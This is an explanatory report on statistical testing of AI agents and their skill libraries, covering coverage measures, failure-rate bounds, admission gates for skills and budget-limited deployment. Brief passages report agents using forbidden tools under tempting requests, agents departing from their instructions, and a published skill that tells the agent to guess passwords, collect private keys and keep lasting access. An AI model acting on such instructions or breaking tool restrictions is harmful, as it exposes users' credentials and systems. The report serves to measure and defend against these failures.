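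Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in studies that record only whether a suite detects one particular fault. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect the fault. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. When nearly every suite succeeds, even a perfect measure of test quality can reach a correlation of only about 0.56. This problem does not directly affect the 2014 results, which were based on the share of many mutants that each suite detected.

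Another 2014 study, by Gopinath and others, compared 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between coverage and mutant detection. The two findings are compatible. Projects with high coverage tend to have better tests, but coverage is a weak guide to which of several equally large suites for the same program is best.

Code coverage also cannot reveal missing code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the comparison of n and m. Two ordinary tests run every line and pass, and only a test with n greater than m reveals the fault.

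One proposed measure of coverage is the share of a prompt's requirements that the tests check. To decide whether a test checks a requirement, the method increases a language model's attention to that requirement and sees whether the model then assigns the test a higher probability. On two sets of programming problems, tests generated to increase this measure found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to increase code coverage.

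These experiments tested programs that models had written from prompts. But a skill, like a prompt, is mostly written instructions, so a developer could list its rules and write a test for each that fails if the agent ignores that rule. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that talk to customers and uses a similar measure, the share of documented behaviours that valid tests cover. The agents had few real faults, so the researchers added some, such as a tool that returns wrong data, and checked whether the tests detected them.

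### Five coverage measures for agents

*AgentAssay* defines five measures, of which tool coverage is the simplest:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called ÷ tools available |
| Path | Different paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
| State | 1 − exp(−states seen ÷ λ) |
| Boundary | Extreme input values tested ÷ all the extreme values listed |
| Model | Models tested ÷ models the agent should support |

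A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. A state is a simplified description of the agent's situation, such as its current step and what it has learned so far, and λ is the number of different states developers expect.

In a hypothetical test suite, an agent with six tools attempts each task ten times, always using the same two tools.

| Task | Tools used |
|---|---|
| Find last month's sales report | Search, file reader |
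| Invite a client to a meeting | Calendar, email |
| Pay an invoice | Account lookup, payment |

The tests call all six tools, so tool coverage is 100%. But six tools form 15 pairs, and the tests use only three of those pairs together, so pair coverage is 20%. One of the untested pairs is the file reader and email, which together could leak private files.

The payment tool also gets full credit even if all ten runs pay the same $100 invoice. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that tool coverage ignores how an agent uses a tool, which is partly why it includes boundary coverage. In the 200-item library, 40 tasks that use five items each could reach full tool coverage in 40 runs, or 0.4% of the budget, but they would cover at most 400 of the 19,900 pairs of items, or 2%.

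Path coverage is harder to calculate because nobody knows how many paths are possible. *AgentAssay* estimates the number with a formula from ecology called Chao1:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the 30 runs in the example followed eight paths, three of them once and two of them twice. The estimate is 8 + 9/4, or 10.25 paths, so path coverage is 78%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 13 and coverage falls to 69%, even though the tests have covered one more path.

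State coverage depends on the choice of λ. If the runs reached 30 states, coverage is 78% with a λ of 20 but 45% with a λ of 50. Developers have to estimate λ from earlier runs, and two teams with different estimates cannot compare their scores.

*AgentAssay* argues that higher coverage leads to more fault detection and cites its experiments as confirmation, but those experiments report the length, cost and speed of runs, not the number of faults found. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

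*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* adds a useful measure for tools that an agent must not use. Such a tool counts as tested only if the test gives the agent a reason to call it and the log records what happened, such as a refusal or an attempted call. The absence of a call is not enough, because the agent may have had no reason to make one.

However, the paper's method of reaching coverage can hide unreliable behaviour. A language model writes a request and revises it up to four times, stopping when the expected behaviour occurs. In one example, an assistant was supposed to hand users over to a Spanish-speaking agent if they preferred Spanish. It answered the first three requests itself and handed the user over on the fourth. The handover counts as covered, although it happened in only one of four attempts. Developers should keep the results of all attempts.

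Basic coverage can also be too easy to reach. *FLARE* (2026), a tool for testing groups of agents that work together, found that ordinary runs often reached it because many of these agents are simple and have only one task. *FLARE* still found failures in such systems, including 15 in which agents departed from their instructions.

### How thoroughly developers test agents

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, August 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Developers use their own mix of unusual cases, samples of recorded runs and acceptable failure rates. The article also cites a study of open-source agent projects that found only 7% to 8% of tests covered areas such as security, speed and recovery from broken tools.

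*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) similarly found that most quality checks in 157 open-source agent projects confirmed basic functions or restricted high-risk actions. These checks gave only partial protection against harmful actions.

In October, *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the tests of ten widely used agents. It concentrated on the parts of each harness that process the model's output, such as by reading a tool call or deciding whether to allow it. The table shows how much of this code the developers' tests ran and how many mutants they detected.

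| Agent | Lines run | Branches run | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
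| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Average | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of the lines but missed 29% of the mutants. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no suite can detect them all. But running a line is not enough to test it, because the test also has to check the result.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decisions in this code. The tests covered every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25% and none for 50%. They fully covered 38% of the decisions about tool calls, but only 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work. Tool calls are easier to imitate in a test because they have a fixed format. Developers who want to test error recovery have to recreate everything that led up to the error.

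The researchers then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. On a set of 250 past bugs in the agents, its tests detected 43 and missed the other 83%, while the best competing tool detected 2.

Developers usually run these tests with prepared responses in place of a real model. The tests are cheap and use none of the evaluation budget, so there is little excuse for leaving so much of the harness untested, but they cannot show which tool a real model would choose.

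### The failure rate after a clean record

If an agent fails a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

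p ≈ 3/n

If all n test runs pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and about 6.3/n if two fail.

If the company splits its budget evenly and an item passes all 50 of its runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%. That is acceptable for a tool that searches old emails, but not for one that sends money. To show that an item fails less than once in 1,000 runs, the company needs about 2,995 runs without a failure. The budget covers that many runs for only three items, and testing all ten irreversible items this way would take about 30,000 runs.

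| Clean runs of one item | 95% upper bound on its failure rate | Items that 10,000 runs can test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 33 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 |

If all 200 items pass all 50 of their runs, the combined 10,000 passes also show that the average failure rate across the items is below 0.03%. But one item could still fail far more often than the average. If it fails 6% of the time and the other 199 never fail, the average is 0.03%.

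The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often wrong for agents. *AgentAssay* notes that a model provider may reuse stored answers to identical requests, limit the request rate so that some calls take longer than others, or update the model during the tests. Repeating the same few tasks is a more common problem. Suppose a payment tool always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, which are 8% of the real ones. If the company picks ten real invoices at random and runs each five times, there is a 43% chance that none of them is in a foreign currency. With 50 different invoices, each run once, the chance is 1.5%. In the worst case, repeated runs of a task always give the same result, so 50 runs of ten tasks count as only ten and the bound is 26%.

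Other problems reduce the number of useful runs. At the lowest rate of skill use in SkillsBench, only about 23 of 50 runs would test a skill's instructions, and the bound for those instructions would be 12%. If the verifier detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

### Matching the tests to real use

A failure rate also depends on what people ask the agent to do. John Musa, in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993), recommended choosing tests according to how often each kind of task occurs in real use. His method is to identify the customers and types of user, list the system's modes and functions, and then assign a probability to each operation. A company with an agent already in use can take many of these probabilities from its logs, but it has to estimate them for a new skill.

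If the tests do not match real use, a clean record is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests. Suppose the company has 300 clean runs, but only 2% of them involved refunds, which make up 10% of real requests. If every other kind of request is no more common in real use than in the tests, the upper bound on the real failure rate is up to five times as high, or 5% instead of 1%.

Tests that look for failures, like those in the airline trial, overstate the failure rate instead. Here is an invented example in which a company deliberately tests rare payments more heavily than their share of real use:

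| Kind of payment | Share of real use | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoice | 90% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Foreign invoice | 9% | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Refund | 1% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The agent failed 27 of 300 runs, or 9%. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the company can multiply each kind's failure rate by its share of use:

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 6% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.6%

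Reweighting gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 300 runs chosen at random from real use. The random sample is more precise because it has more domestic invoices. But it would include only about three refunds, so the company would probably not learn that the agent fails 20% of them.

Reweighting works only if the company knows how common each kind of task is and has tested every kind. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* tried to make agents use forbidden tools and succeeded for 23 of 248 restrictions, or 9.3%. The requests were written to tempt the agent, and the testing system could try several for each restriction, so 9.3% is not the share of real requests that would cause a violation. Reweighting can't correct the figure because nobody knows how often real users would send such requests.

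Adaptive testing creates a similar problem. If it drops a scenario after two passes, the scenario's recorded failure rate is zero, and it stays zero after reweighting.

A separate random sample avoids these problems. The company could draw 300 real tasks from its logs, run each one once and use the results only to report the failure rate. This would take 3% of the budget. If all the tasks pass, the failure rate for that mixture of tasks is below 1% with 95% confidence. If some fail and developers fix the agent, they need a new sample to measure the new version, because they changed the agent to pass the old one.

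### Behaviour that no test has shown

Even a random sample can miss unusual behaviour. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates how much is missing by treating software testing as a search for new species. Its main application is fuzzing, in which a program sends many automatically generated inputs to the software under test. Each path through the software counts as a species, and the Good–Turing formula, which Good-UCB also uses, estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one.

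In the example with six tools, three of the 30 runs followed a path that appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will follow a new path is therefore 3/30, or 10%. The Chao1 estimate is that there are about two such paths. If the company makes 1,000 runs and sees 20 paths exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate falls to 2%. The company can also calculate the Good–Turing estimate from logs of real use, because it doesn't require a verifier.

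The estimate depends on what counts as the same path. If the definition includes the exact wording of every tool call, nearly every long run will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If it includes only the names of the tools, the estimate may be close to zero even though runs differ in important ways. Developers therefore need a definition that separates the cases they care about, such as payments above and below an approval limit.

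The estimate also assumes that the runs are a random sample. If developers choose tests that they expect to produce new paths, the result no longer applies to ordinary use. A familiar path is also not necessarily safe, because an agent can look up an account and pay an invoice in the usual order but enter the wrong amount.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are unacceptable even if they are very rare. Suppose the company's agent makes 1,000 payments a day, and the company wants fewer than one serious error a year. The failure rate then has to be below 1 in 365,000, and by the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.1 million clean runs. These would cost about $98,000 or $4.9 million at the two prices used earlier, $0.09 and $4.52 a run, and would take nine years at 10,000 runs a month. The company in the retesting example changes its model four times a year, and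 it would have to start again with each new model.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this problem for systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such systems may need a failure rate below one in a billion hours. To show this by the rule of three, one system would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure, and 1,000 copies in parallel would still need about 340 years.

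Adding a second system as a backup does not make a low error rate easier to prove. If two checks each miss one payment error in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error only once in a million. But two language models may misunderstand the same invoice in the same way, and Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish that the mistakes are independent either. To confirm a rate of one in a million directly, the company would have to run both checks on about three million payments with errors in them, and no error could get past both.

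Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if people start with no strong opinion about a system's reliability, a long period without failures gives it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. The same is true of separate runs. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at first, then after n passes the probability that the next m runs also pass is

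(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean test payments, the chance that the next 3,000 payments all succeed is about 50%. At 1,000 payments a day, 3,000 payments is three days of use. The chance that the next 30,000 all succeed is 9%.

A company can start from a more optimistic assumption if it has good reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a long record with similar tools or a mathematical proof that part of the harness cannot exceed a spending limit. But Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence rarely supports claims far beyond what testing can show. If a company tests its agent 3,000 times and then says it will make only one serious error in a million payments, nearly all of the company's confidence comes from something other than the tests.

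## Testing a skill before it is admitted to a library

An admission gate is a rule that lets a skill into a library only if it passes a test. A gate can require evidence that the skill helps the agent, evidence that it does no serious harm, or both. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because a skill can raise the agent's pass rate and also send private files to a stranger.

### What NVIDIA requires

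The chip company NVIDIA publishes a catalogue of skills and sets out its release process in NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*. The process has five parts:

| Part | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Scan | Risky instructions or code, licences and personal data |
| Duplicate search | Whether the catalogue already has a skill for the same job |
| Live test | How well agents do a set of tasks with and without the skill |
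| Skill card | Who owns the skill, what it is for and what its known risks are |
| Signature | Whether the files are the ones that NVIDIA reviewed |

NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* also tells skill authors to declare any use of tools, files or the network. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the whole folder, so a strict check should fail if someone adds a file after signing. The live test checks whether the skill works, which the signature does not show. NVIDIA considers a skill unready for release if it fails to improve performance, however well it does on security.

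The live test is the pipeline's weak point because skill authors supply the tasks and could write a skill to fit them. The pipeline's description also gives no minimum number of tasks, and a useless skill can easily look good on a few.

### Ten tasks per skill are too few

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SKILL-USE, tested 98 public software engineering skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They paired each skill with a real software project and had a language model write ten tasks that the skill should help with, along with programs to check the results. Agents attempted every task once with the skill and once without it in each of four combinations of model and harness, for 3,920 pairs of runs. The harness loaded the full skill at the start, so the results do not depend on whether the agent chose to open it.

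The average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Of the 98 skills, four helped significantly, two hurt significantly, and 92 had no significant effect. The most helpful skill raised the score by 17.7 percentage points because it led the agent to use a code library that the tasks expected. The most harmful lowered it by 17.0 points, partly because the agent followed the skill's templates instead of the task's instructions. Results also depended on the harness, as 40 of the skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other with the same model.

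A skill can help without showing a significant effect. If it helps on five of its ten tasks in one setup and changes nothing on the other five, the p-value is 6.25%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The six significant results are also uncertain, because testing 98 useless skills at that threshold can flag about five by chance.

Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) reanalysed the data in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* and found no significant benefit for any of the 392 combinations of skill and setup after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the effects are probably real, however, because skills that had looked helpful in one setup had an average gain of 7.9 points in the other three.

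### Three ways to admit a useless skill

More tasks would help, but a gate also makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, which creates further sources of error. Chettupalli and Dingari measured three of them in simulations.

Stopping an exam as soon as the results look good lets more useless skills into the library. A conventional test at the 5% level admits about 5% of useless skills if developers fix the number of tasks in advance. When researchers repeated the test after every task and stopped at the first significant result, it admitted 20% to 34.5% of useless skills.

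Testing many skills will let some useless ones pass by chance. In a simulated library where 94% of candidates had no effect, 52% of the skills that passed an ordinary test were useless.

Finally, authors can edit a rejected skill slightly and submit it again. With up to 20 submissions, a useless skill passed 42.4% of the time when the gate controlled only for early stopping. Its chance of passing any single exam was about 2.7%, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts was about 42% (1 − 0.973²⁰).

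### Hidden tasks and a betting score

Chettupalli and Dingari designed a gate to control all three errors. It needs a program that can generate many variants of a task, such as server logs with different contents. An exam then has four steps:

1. The registry records a digital fingerprint of the skill, which would change if anyone edited the files.
2. The examiner chooses a secret number and the exam's rules, and publishes a fingerprint of both.
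3. A public service releases a new random number, which the examiner combines with the secret to generate the variants.
4. After the exam, the examiner reveals the secret so that anyone can regenerate the variants and check the decision.

The author cannot fit the skill to variants that do not exist yet, and the examiner cannot pick favourable ones. The procedure does not protect against an examiner who leaks the secret.

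The agent attempts each variant with and without the skill at about the same time. Reusing old results for the runs without the skill would save money, but it can make the exam unreliable. In a simulation where the provider had improved its model since those runs, every statistical test the researchers tried admitted useless skills at least 65% of the time.

The gate combines the results into a score that works like a gambler's winnings. It starts at 1, and before each variant it stakes a share *b* of its current value on the skill:

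score after n variants = (1 + b × D₁) × (1 + b × D₂) × … × (1 + b × Dₙ)

D is 1 if the agent passes only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the two results are the same. Here is an invented example with a stake of one quarter (a bet of 1/2 in the paper's notation):

| Variant | With the skill | Without the skill | Multiply by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | 1.25 | 1.25 |
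| 2 | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Pass | Fail | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 6 | Pass | Fail | 1.25 | 1.83 |

With a 5% limit on false admissions, the gate admits the skill when the score reaches 20. This skill needs 11 more wins in a row. A skill that wins every time needs 14 wins.

A useless skill wins and loses equally often, so the multipliers of 1.25 and 0.75 average to 1 and its expected score stays at 1. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, its score therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20. This limit covers the entire exam, so the examiner can check the score after every variant and stop at any time.

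The best stake depends on how often the skill wins and loses. If a skill wins on 25% of variants and loses on 8%, reaching a score of 20 takes about 91 variants with a stake of one quarter, 65 with one half and 103 with three quarters. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the recommended version of the gate runs many stakes side by side and uses a weighted average of their scores.

A second score rises with evidence that the skill's benefit is less than five percentage points, and the gate rejects the skill if this score gets high enough. In simulations with a maximum of 600 variants per exam, adding this score cut the average number used to test a useless skill from 570 to 362.

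### Stricter limits for later exams

To control errors across the library, the gate gives each exam its own limit on false admissions, using a method called e-LOND:

limit for exam t = 5% × γₜ × (number of skills admitted so far + 1)

The values of γ shrink from one exam to the next and add up to 1. The first exam has a limit of 2.19%, and the fourth has 0.24% if no skill has passed yet. The score a skill needs is 1 divided by the limit, so it rises from about 46 to about 420. The number of variants needed rises much less because the score grows by multiplication. With a stake of one quarter, a skill that always wins needs 18 variants in the first exam and 28 in the fourth.

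This keeps the expected share of useless skills among those admitted below 5%. In simulated histories of 200 exams where 80% of candidates were useless, the correction reduced that share from 10.1% to 0.1%. It also reduced the percentage of good skills that were admitted from 95% to 82%.

For resubmissions, the gate divides another 5% among attempts at the same skill, with 2.19% for the first, 0.72% for the second and less for each later one. It then applies either this limit or the library's, whichever is lower. A useless skill submitted 20 times passes 2.4% of the time under the resubmission limits, compared with 42.4% without them. After the first 50 or so exams, the library's limit is nearly always the lower one, so the resubmission limits rarely make an exam harder to pass. The resubmission limits fail if an author can resubmit a skill under a new name without the registry detecting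 it.

A company that tests its candidates once per release may not need the betting gate. It can fix the number of tasks, wait until every test has finished, and correct for the number of skills tested. When Chettupalli and Dingari did this with the 18 comparisons per skill in SkillsBench, 21 of 87 skills passed, compared with an average of 2.4 when they treated the same skills as arriving one at a time and used the betting gate.

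### Trials with live models

Chettupalli and Dingari then ran the gate with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. They tested both their own skills and skills written by others. Each placebo was general advice of about the same length as the real skill.

| Task | Skill | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Placebo | Rejected after 209 variants | Rejected after 232 |
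| Server logs | Placebo plus answers to 300 public examples | Rejected after 191 | Rejected after 168 |
| Server logs | Wrong instructions | Rejected after 150 | Rejected after 111 |
| Server logs | Helpful instructions | Admitted after 28 | Admitted after 29 |
| Sales orders | Placebo | Rejected after 209 | Rejected after 168 |
| Sales orders | Wrong instructions | Rejected after 26 | Rejected after 18 |
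| Sales orders | Helpful instructions | Admitted after 52 | Admitted after 50 |
| Academic references | Placebo | Rejected after 69 | Undecided after 600 |
| Academic references | Published skill | Admitted after 72 | Admitted after 64 |
| News style | Placebo | Admitted after 44 | Admitted after 68 |
| News style | Published skill | Admitted after 13 | Admitted after 16 |
| Commit messages | Placebo | Rejected after 162 | Rejected after 186 |
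| Commit messages | Published skill | Admitted after 11 | Admitted after 12 |
| Mathematics | Placebo | Rejected after 144 | Rejected after 62 |
| Mathematics | Three published skills | Rejected after 48 to 161 | Rejected after 46 to 139 |
| Mathematics | Wrong instructions | Rejected after 29 | Undecided after 600 |

With Haiku, the helpful skill for server logs won on all 28 variants in the fourth exam of its series, exactly the number of wins required with the quarter stake. The list of 300 answers was useless because none of the hidden variants matched the public examples.

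The news-style placebo contained none of the rules that the verifier checked, but Haiku passed nine of 44 variants with it and one without it, and Nemotron passed eight of 68 with it and none without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice about newsroom work led the models to apply style rules they had already learned. They do not count this as a false admission, because the text did raise the pass rate. However, passing the gate does not prove that a skill's specific instructions helped.

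Similarly, in mathematics, the deliberately wrong skill raised Nemotron's pass rate by 5.7 points on tasks from a Google DeepMind question generator. Its instructions were to trust short rules instead of long calculations, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 35% to 1%. The gate did not admit this skill within 600 variants. If the measured gain is accurate, admitting it would typically have taken about 1,200.

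These trials were cheap. The first series, with Haiku, cost $2.33 for 624 pairs of answers. But the models answered short questions with the skill's text already in front of them, so the trials do not show whether an agent would open the skill. The researchers then tried the gate on the SkillsBench tasks with a working agent, treating all the skills as one library. This cost about $75, and harness failures left only 29 of the 87 tasks usable. The score reached 2.25, below the required 20.

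### How many skills 10,000 runs can certify

Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that the median helpful skill in SkillsBench would need 56 hidden variants (95% confidence interval 31 to 75) to pass a single exam with a 5% limit. It would need 135 (62 to 178) with library-wide control, which divides the limit by the number of skills. If each variant takes one run with the skill and one without, the company's 10,000 runs would be enough to certify about 89 skills with the single-exam limit, or 37 with library-wide control.

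Two runs per variant is optimistic, though. Each comparison in the SkillsBench data averages three runs with the skill and three without, which makes it less noisy than a single pair. At six runs per variant, the totals fall by two thirds:

| Runs per variant | Skills certified, 5% limit per exam | Skills certified, library-wide control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 37 |
| 6 | 29 | 12 |

The estimates also rest on an assumption that the researchers could not check. SkillsBench has no hidden variants, so they treated each skill's results in 18 combinations of model and harness as results on 18 variants of a task.

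Luck also lowers the estimates, because they include only the 60 skills with a positive measured gain. When the researchers chose skills using half of the combinations, the library-wide estimate was 75 variants on that half and 109 on the other. The figure of 135 is also only a median, and under library-wide control, 19% of the helpful skills would not pass within 600 variants.

The largest omission is the runs spent on candidates that do not help. Rejecting one useless skill takes an average of 362 variants, or 724 runs, which is more than it takes to certify a typical good one. In the simulated library where 94% of candidates had no effect, the gate with library-wide control used 23,702 runs for each helpful skill it admitted, more than twice the company's budget. The company can improve on this by trying candidates informally first and holding exams only for the promising ones. This doesn't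 bias the exams, because each one uses new variants.

Someone also has to write the program that generates the variants. Reviewing 135 tasks by hand at half an hour each would take more than 67 hours per skill. The certificate applies only to the model and harness used in the exam, so upgrading the model requires another exam.

### Testing a change to the whole library

Comparing one skill with no skill cannot show how a library of such skills will affect an agent. In *SkillsInjector* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents given entire skill libraries at once had an average pass rate of 24.8%, compared with 40.2% without skills.

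The system in *GRASP* tests each change as part of the library it would join. It keeps a library of up to ten skills, and after each batch of tasks a language model proposes up to four changes, each of which adds, edits or removes a skill. The system tries every proposal on 36 other tasks from the training set, up to 18 that the agent previously failed and up to 18 that it passed. It also runs the current library on them again, to allow for results that change by chance. It accepts a change only if

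(F_new − F_old) − (R_new − R_old) > 0 and R_new ≤ R_old

where F is the number of previously failed tasks that now pass and R is the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. Suppose that the current library has two fixes and one regression. The system could accept a proposal with six fixes and one regression, but it would reject one with ten fixes and two regressions, even though its net gain is larger.

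With the model gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with electronic health records, from 40.6% to 88.8%. The researchers then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 88.8% |
| No limit on regressions | 81.8% |
| Only counts fixes | 80.2% |
| Can add skills but not edit or remove them | 80.2% |
| Runs the tests, then lets the skill writer choose | 70.8% |
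| Runs the tests, then chooses at random | 67.2% |
| No gate, four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
| No gate, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |
| No skills | 40.6% |

The gate clearly matters, and the two versions that ignored their test results show that its benefit did not come from the extra computing. The evidence for the limit on regressions is weaker, because removing the limit lowered the score by 7.0 points, while the complete method's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between repetitions. The researchers also added the gate to five other methods of learning from experience. With one proposal at a time, the gate improved their accuracy on familiar kinds of task by 1.6 to 15.0 points but did not help on unfamiliar ones.

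The rule does not control false admissions, because a net gain of one task is enough. If a proposed change had no effect, and each of the 36 tasks had a 10% chance of coming out differently from its old result on any run, the change would still pass about 37% of the time. Such mistakes are less serious for this system than for a public registry, because the system can edit or remove a bad skill later. A round of testing takes about 168 runs on average, so 10,000 runs would be enough for about 59 rounds, each of which accepts at most one change.

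### Evidence that a skill does no serious harm

A skill's effect on pass rate is a poor guide to its safety. Chettupalli and Dingari scanned the 232 skills that come with the SkillsBench tasks and found no significant relationship between risk scores and gains in pass rate. The scanner gave eight skills its worst rating, and in three separate readings, language models consistently judged one of them a real concern. That skill contained instructions to guess passwords, collect private keys and give the agent lasting access to a computer, none of which the task required.

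*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) found a similar separation in 226 public skills and rated more than 7% of them as risky. Its system, SkillAudit, uses a language model to look for 21 risk patterns, such as hidden instructions or access to passwords. For each risk it finds, SkillAudit builds a task to test whether the agent acts on that risk.

SkillAudit provides much less evidence that a skill is useful, because it uses only three paired tasks per skill. A useless skill that wins or loses each task at random would win all three one time in eight. The system also aims its tasks at things the agent cannot already do, so the measured gain is probably larger than users would see in ordinary work.

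| Gate or test | Evidence that the skill helps | Evidence about serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Ten tasks with and without the skill | None, apart from large drops in the pass rate |
| Chettupalli and Dingari | Hidden paired tests with limits on false admissions | None from the exam itself; the researchers recommend a separate scan |
| *GRASP* | Net gain on 36 tasks | A limit on new failures, but no security test |
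| *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* | Three paired tasks | A scan, then tests of whether the agent acts on each risk |
| NVIDIA | The author's tasks with and without the skill | A scan and a review of risks and permissions |

A gate can also reject a skill without proving it harmful. In the exam on sales orders, Haiku passed one of 26 variants with the wrong instructions and ten without them, but the confidence interval still included a benefit of up to 16.6 points. The evidence was enough to keep the skill out, but not to warn people who had already installed it.

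Paired exams are also too short to reveal rare accidents. If an agent completes 135 runs with a payment skill and never pays the wrong account, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, by the rule of three. GRASP's limit on regressions is even weaker, because it depends on at most 18 tasks that used to pass. A change that breaks 5% of such tasks has a 40% chance of breaking none of those 18.

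## Whether the evaluation budget should limit deployment

An admission gate judges one skill at a time, so a company can admit every skill that passes and still end up with more than it can retest. A stricter rule would apply to the whole library: a developer should not enable more than it can test to a stated standard. If item i needs cᵢ runs to meet the standard and the budget is B runs, the enabled items have to satisfy

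Σ cᵢ ≤ B

How much this rule removes depends mostly on the standard. If the company with 200 items and 10,000 runs only has to show that each item fails in less than 6% of runs, 50 clean runs per item are enough, and it can enable the whole library. Suppose it instead wants failure rates below 10% for items that only read information, 1% for those that make reversible changes and 0.1% for those that take irreversible actions. By the rule of three, these take about 30, 300 and 3,000 clean runs each, or 46,500 for the library. The company then has to choose:

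| Choice | Read-only items (of 150) | Reversible items (of 40) | Irreversible items (of 10) | Total enabled | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many items as possible | 150 | 18 | 0 | 168 | 9,900 |
| One irreversible item | 150 | 8 | 1 | 159 | 9,900 |
| Three irreversible items | 33 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 9,990 |

With the first choice, users keep every search but lose all ten irreversible actions and 22 of the reversible ones. The agent could prepare a payment, but the user would have to send it. This estimate is optimistic, because one failed run raises the number of runs an item needs by more than half, and none of these runs deliberately tests a combination of items.

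Developers could use the evaluation budget to limit the number of tools and skills an agent has, how quickly they add new ones, which combinations they permit, or which tasks and settings they serve. They could also start with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates.

### Limits on number and rate

OpenAI already limits the number of tools, but not because of testing. OpenAI's *Function calling* currently advises making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn for the sake of accuracy, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion". OpenAI also has a hard limit, which Microsoft put at 128 tools. A forum post by milynnus (2026), *OpenAI's tool limit is 128 per request exited 400 error code*, suggests that this limit still applied in May. The largest MCP server in Microsoft's survey would exceed it alone, with 256 tools.

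Neither figure limits the size of a library. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes how developers can hold back most tools until the model needs them. A company with 200 items could keep them all and show its agent 20 at a time. Users would lose little unless the search missed the right tool, but the company would have just as much to test, because any of the 19,900 pairs could still appear in the same run.

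If the company added only what it could test, the retesting estimates would allow 27 new items in the first year. Those items would need retesting too, so the number would fall to 14 in the second year, seven in the third and four in the fourth. Soon the company would have to remove an old item before it could add a new one. Users would keep what they have but wait longer for anything else. Any catalogue that requires a test before release, as NVIDIA's does, can likewise grow only as fast as people can test.

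### Limits on combinations and tasks

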